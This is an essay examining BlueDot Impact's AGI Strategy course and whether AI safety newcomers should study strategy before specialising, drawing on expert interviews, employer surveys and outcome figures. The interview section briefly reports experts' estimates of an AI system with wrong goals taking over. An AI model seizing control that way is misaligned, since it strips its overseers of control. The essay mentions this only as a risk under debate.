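Unit 3 changed more. Three pathways, on loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse, replaced the four options, and a part called "Bring the arguments together" now follows them. BlueDot no longer labels the pathways as options, so participants probably study all three and then compare them. That would suit a course about priorities better than the spring arrangement, because participants would judge each danger after looking at the others. Loss of control also now has its own pathway. In the spring, the overview covered AI takeover, but participants could not choose it as a separate pathway.

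The drawback is a shorter list of dangers. Infrastructure collapse and gradual disempowerment no longer have their own headings, though BlueDot may cover parts of them under the new ones. The three remaining dangers nearly match those in BlueDot's short introduction, *Future of AI*, which lists terrorism, authoritarianism and loss of control. People who take the introduction and then AGI Strategy will see much the same list twice, and may come to see it as more settled than it is.

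In unit 4, "Strategies for the AGI Transition" replaced "Defence in Depth". Participants start by "orienting to the strategy", then cover the technical challenge, the period after the transition to AGI, and "pacing and alternative strategies". They then examine objections and write or discuss their own assessment of the situation. The singular "the strategy" suggests BlueDot now presents one main plan and asks participants to test it against others.

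Unlike the layers, a main plan with alternatives and objections gives participants something definite to argue with, which Jamie Bernardi thought a good curriculum should do. It also gives BlueDot more influence over what newcomers believe, so it matters a lot how strong those alternatives and objections are.

Unit 5 kept almost the same structure but added a section on BlueDot's programmes. Participants still finish by choosing a focus and making a plan.

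### One participant's project

A microbiologist working on science and innovation in Nigeria published an account of what the course had changed. They arrived with a vague idea that metagenomics could help countries prepare for pandemics. Metagenomics means sequencing all the genetic material in a sample to identify the organisms present, including ones nobody was looking for.

The idea became more specific during the course. Many health agencies look for outbreaks by testing sewage, but large parts of Nigeria have no wastewater system to test and no central monitoring. The microbiologist proposed a solar-powered mobile laboratory with portable sequencing equipment. It would travel between rural regions and take random samples, so that it could detect a new disease in places that existing warning systems miss.

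The course helped a microbiologist with an interest in pandemics settle on a specific gap and a way to fill it, which is the result BlueDot promises. This example is weaker evidence that a general course helps people choose between fields, because the microbiologist had largely made that choice already and did not change fields.

The account praised the course for treating AGI as a matter of incentives, coordination and institutions as well as technology. But it criticised AGI strategy discussions for assuming strong institutions, reliable infrastructure and coordinated government, which many countries lack. A data annotator who works on AI safety tests in Korean replied that evaluators make a similar mistake when they assume their criteria work in every language and culture. The account's criticism applies to the spring syllabus, because treaties, compliance checks and national AGI projects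 all need capable states. A participant whose government cannot monitor disease outbreaks may reasonably put basic detection first.

The microbiologist was less sure about the community, which BlueDot gives as a main reason to apply instead of studying alone. The microbiologist wrote that exchanging ideas could broaden a person's view and that most people would probably enjoy a cohort, but that the community seemed biased towards certain kinds of people and places, and that nobody in biosecurity had shown interest in the mobile laboratory. The microbiologist had asked for collaborators and funding for a pilot, and said in a later comment that the project was still "basically in my head".

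## Should newcomers study strategy before they specialise? Arguments and evidence

BlueDot gives its reasons for the recommended order in a few sentences on its course pages and does not set them out as a full argument. The reconstruction below is not BlueDot's own wording, but its advice seems to need all four premises:

1. Some problems in AI safety matter much more than others.
2. A newcomer can form a useful view of those problems in about 25 hours.
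3. That view changes which role the person goes on to choose.
4. Taking the general course first costs little.

If one of these premises is false, AGI Strategy may still be worth taking, but there is less reason to take it first. Most people whose arguments bear on the premises were writing about careers or research in general, several before the course existed. None of them criticises the course directly.

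### Importance and personal fit

Richard Ngo, who compiled the original alignment curriculum, advises people to choose between kinds of AI safety work mainly by personal fit, by which he means a combination of what they are really good at and what they really enjoy. He already believes AGI safety is the area where people can do the most good. Within it, he thinks being a great fit rather than a mediocre one affects a person's impact more than the other differences between most pairs of jobs.

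Suppose one problem is twice as important as another, but an engineer would get five times as much done on the less important one. The engineer would then do two and a half times as much good by working on the less important problem. A course on priorities would have helped the engineer compare the importance of the two problems, which matters less in this case than how much the engineer would get done on each.

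Ngo also thinks people find out what work suits them more by doing concrete projects with quick feedback than by reading. Someone might learn from five units of reading, writing and discussion that they enjoy arguing about policy, but they would not learn whether they can debug an experiment.

However, Ngo's claim is about jobs, and he thinks the projects people pursue within them differ enormously in value. In his view, one plan for governing AI could be ten or even a hundred times as effective as another, and many newcomers overrate certain lines of alignment research. A person could therefore spend years on a weak project in a job that suits them perfectly. Knowing strategy would help them avoid that, but they could learn it either before or after choosing a field.

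In *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, BlueDot's chief executive offers to mentor people at MATS, a programme in which junior researchers work on AI safety under experienced mentors. Those who want to found a company start with scenarios and threats, narrow these down to one threat, and then look for promising interventions that overlap with their skills. Choosing a threat before an intervention suits founders better than employees, because a founder decides what an organisation will work on and a job applicant usually doesn't.

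### Forming a view in 25 hours

Experts disagree about the problems that newcomers would be trying to rank. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 of them, held between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean chose people partly for their seniority and their variety of opinion and background, and partly because they were easy to reach. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential organisation that many interviewees criticised, was available. The interviews were loosely structured, so when McLean reports that seven people held a view, it means at least seven raised it.

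Seven interviewees accepted, to some degree, the usual story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two rejected it. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at around 1% and was more worried about extreme inequality becoming permanent, which she put at around 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems unable to follow social and legal rules would destroy the trust that institutions such as banks depend on.

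They disagreed about remedies too. Mechanistic interpretability was the most popular research direction, but while six people favoured it, two opposed it. Three wanted to slow AI development, while another thought proposals for a pause were a panicked response to baseless fears. Belrose wanted more open-source AI so that elites would not control the technology, whereas another interviewee saw the misuse of open models as a threat to humanity's survival.

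A newcomer will not settle these disputes in 25 hours, but can still form a useful view of them. Someone who learns why Belrose wants open models and why others fear them can see which assumptions their own choice depends on. This is much easier than ranking every problem correctly, and a short course could plausibly teach it.

Newcomers could save even those 25 hours by adopting an expert's priorities. This is sensible where experts agree, since a beginner is more likely to be wrong than people who have studied the subject for years. But where experts disagree, the beginner has to choose whom to follow, and needs some understanding of the dispute to choose well.

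Four of McLean's interviewees thought that people in AI safety did too little thinking of their own. One of them, Ole Jorgensen, said that many people probably defer to others without realising it. Jamie Bernardi, BlueDot's co-founder, pointed out that AI safety had become very influential in policy while relying on the judgement of very few people. If newcomers all defer to those few people, they will also repeat their mistakes.

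A strategy course can reduce this problem by giving participants some practice in judging arguments when they compare conflicting texts and write their own assessment. But BlueDot selects the texts, and thousands of people study them, so participants may end up deferring to the syllabus instead. The spring 2026 syllabus increased that risk by making the most sceptical readings on AI timelines optional.

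### From a view to a role

The premise with the least evidence is that studying strategy changes which jobs people take. A participant could leave the course with a sensible view of priorities and take the job they would have taken anyway. BlueDot's published outcome figures do not show how many people moved between parts of the field after taking a course.

A few of McLean's interviewees objected to the interview project itself because they thought that people in AI safety spend too much time on theories of impact, meaning explanations of how a piece of work would reduce the danger. When McLean asked Ngo, another interviewee, how a better scientific understanding of AI would help, he said that he mostly tried not to make up answers, because understanding helps in ways that people cannot predict. If he is right, some researchers should concentrate on solid science and worry less about exactly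 how it will prevent a disaster.

But people who never examine their theory of impact still act on one. Holly Elmore, who favours public campaigning, told McLean that many people in the field had unconsciously wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. A general course gives people a chance to notice this in themselves, but it can also give them better arguments for what they already wanted to do.

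Learning strategy might also improve someone's work without changing their role. According to *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, researchers need a theory of change at every level, from the research agenda down to that day's experiment. This is a good reason to learn strategy at some point, but a weaker reason to learn it first, because someone already running experiments has more to apply it to.

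### The cost of going first

AGI Strategy takes 25 hours, a small part of the time it takes to enter the field. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* tells readers to expect about a year of learning and job hunting. If that were a full-time year of 2,000 hours, the course would be just over 1% of it. But applicants may have to wait for a start date, and those who treat BlueDot's recommendation as a requirement could lose months if BlueDot rejects them. They can avoid that by reading the curriculum on their own or applying directly for a specialist course.

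The greater danger is that people keep thinking about priorities long after the course should have ended. In the discussion of *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers*, a newcomer describes six months of "floundering", spent thinking about which cause to prioritise, reading career advice and applying unsuccessfully for fellowships. The failed applications may have taken more time than the thinking. Still, another participant said they would have expected a newcomer in that position to take an introductory course, such as BlueDot's, before applying for competitive fellowships. A course that ends on a fixed date with an action plan might well have shortened those six months.

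### What employers ask for

Employers mostly want evidence that a person can do the work, and a short course in strategy provides little of that. BlueDot Impact spoke to more than ten hiring managers at organisations doing technical research, policy and communications. The managers had trouble finding people who cared deeply about AI risk and could lead work independently. Candidates needed a strong record, from either long professional experience or a few impressive projects, but they did not need years in AI safety.

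BlueDot concluded that the biggest barrier for capable people is a lack of context, and recommended AGI Strategy to provide it. That may be true of an experienced engineer or civil servant who knows little about AI risk, but it is less likely to be true of a student, who also lacks a track record. BlueDot also wrote that employers see the course as a strong signal of motivation, but did not say how many employers had told it this. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the job profiles it published are composites.

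A survey by 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, offers more independent support. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) summarises answers from 38 people running organisations in the field. Several said that, except for technical research roles, a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give a candidate enough AI context to be hired, provided the candidate was talented or had one to three years of relevant experience. Barnes does not give a number for "several" or specify which BlueDot course they meant, so a governance course might have served just as well.

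The respondents also strongly urged applicants to publish their work. The people they found hardest to hire included those with policy experience and European citizens who understood AI safety. Spending 25 hours learning about AI could be very worthwhile for someone with policy experience, but someone without that experience would probably gain more from getting some.

MATS found that organisations put even more weight on proven ability. In the last quarter of 2025, it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It described the results as a synthesis of impressions, drawn more from interviews about technical work than about governance. Organisations had too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they looked for candidates who needed little supervision. They most trusted their own experience of working with someone, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement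 they knew. Even a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell whether a researcher could work independently.

In governance, the main gap was knowledge of how government works. Interviewees said people learn much of this through internships and mentoring, and can't get it from reading alone. A strategy course won't teach anyone how to get a proposal through a ministry, though it can explain why a treaty might matter.

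The same interviews also support teaching strategy. One recommendation was to give researchers a broad view of the field, including forecasting, the economics of computing power, which threats are plausible and which research addresses them. Interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI took over more of it, and strategic judgement to become more important. They wanted this breadth in addition to research skill, and MATS does not report anyone asking for breadth first.

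Competition makes a track record more important. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to join the field. It reports that the field had been calling for more people, including from other professions, for at least a year and was now getting them. To compete with these professionals, a newcomer will need a track record as well as the ability to explain the risks well.

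### Specialising first

MATS has taught strategy after alignment. In the winter of 2023–24, it ran weekly strategy discussions for researchers it had already admitted, and assumed the average participant would have completed BlueDot's alignment course. MATS introduced the discussions because participants in the previous summer's programme had been much better at writing concrete research plans than at explaining how their research would make AI safer.

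The sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes each and, over seven weeks, covered topics from how AGI might arise and how hard alignment would be to company policies, regulation and what a good future might look like. The questions were often about participants' own work. For example, participants were asked to find their research on a diagram of the alignment problem and work out which other parts it could help with. They were also asked how their choice of project should depend on when they expected AGI to arrive. Someone who hasn't chosen a project yet can answer these questions only in general terms.

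MATS expected participants to improve mostly through repeated practice, ideally with feedback from a mentor or colleagues, but thought reading and discussion would also help. It ran the discussions again in summer 2024, with a similar curriculum over fewer weeks, so it evidently still thought strategy worth teaching to specialists.

This experience counts against the idea that specialists will pick up strategy without being taught it, but it is weaker evidence for specialising first. The alignment course opened with several weeks on AGI and its dangers, so the participants were not new to strategy. They had also settled on research and only had to decide which research to do, whereas many AGI Strategy applicants have yet to choose between research, policy and something else.

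Ngo argues more directly for starting with a speciality. He advises people entering governance research to pick one topic, such as how to detect data centres, and try to become an expert on it. He thinks a person with no background could make an original contribution within six months. They would gradually learn about neighbouring topics, and could later use their detailed knowledge to do strategy research. He thinks trying to do strategy research from the beginning is a bad plan.

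He gives similar advice to people who have chosen alignment research but have little machine learning experience. He says most of them should prioritise practical research skills over the theory in the alignment curriculum, much of which they can learn as they go.

Ngo's warning does not rule out taking AGI Strategy, because a 25-hour course is a much smaller commitment than trying to produce original strategy research. He also recommends a general governance course to broaden one's knowledge. But his advice suggests that people who have already chosen a direction for good reasons can safely start working in it and study strategy alongside that work.

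### What BlueDot's graduates went on to do

If people who took AGI Strategy first later did better than similar people who did not, that would be stronger evidence than any of these arguments, but BlueDot has not published such a comparison. On its November 2026 homepage, BlueDot says that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". This figure covers all its courses together, and BlueDot does not define an impactful role there, give the number of graduates it counted, or explain how it traced them.

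In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes, including BlueDot and MATS, and raised the same problems. None of the programmes had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Thomas-Walters criticised the evidence but took no position on which course people should take first.

Without a comparison group, nobody can separate the effect of a course from the effect of choosing who takes it. BlueDot favours applicants who are already active, and many of them might have found good jobs anyway. If 20 out of every 100 graduates would have done so, the courses helped five more, but if 25 would have, the courses made no difference to the total. Counting only graduates adds another selection effect, since people who finish a course are probably more determined than those who drop out.

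BlueDot disclosed more about an earlier course. *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers 342 participants, whom BlueDot's staff traced through their online profiles and a survey in January 2024. When BlueDot accepted them, 18 were working on AI safety. About two years later, 123 were working on it more or less full-time.

Of those 105, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. BlueDot credited the course with speeding them up. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believed that most of them would not have entered the field without the course. By BlueDot's own judgement, the course brought in at most 20 people, or about 6% of participants. Even that may be too high, because ChatGPT's release in late 2022 drew many people's attention to AI and could have changed some of their plans.

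These 342 people went straight into a specialist course, and 36% of them were working in the field two years later. Comparing this with the newer 25% doesn't show that specialising first works better, because BlueDot measured the two groups over different periods, and nobody outside BlueDot can tell whether an "impactful role" means the same as full-time work on AI safety.

Thomas-Walters proposed a cheap way to measure what the programmes achieve. Organisations that score applications could compare the later careers of applicants who scored just above and just below the cut-off. The two groups should be similar in ability and motivation, so any difference would probably come from the programme. Researchers could check public profiles after 18 months to see who was working full-time on AI safety. The result would apply mainly to borderline applicants, and most programmes are too small to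 run the study alone. BlueDot, which has trained more than 10,000 people, might be large enough.

That study would still not test whether the order of the courses matters. To test that, BlueDot could find people who want to take both AGI Strategy and a specialist course, and randomly assign which they take first. It could then compare how well they did in the specialist course, whether they changed direction and what work they found. BlueDot could already make a rougher comparison without an experiment, because its governance course admits people whether or not they have taken AGI Strategy. It could compare how the two groups do in that course, as long as it allowed for differences in their earlier experience.
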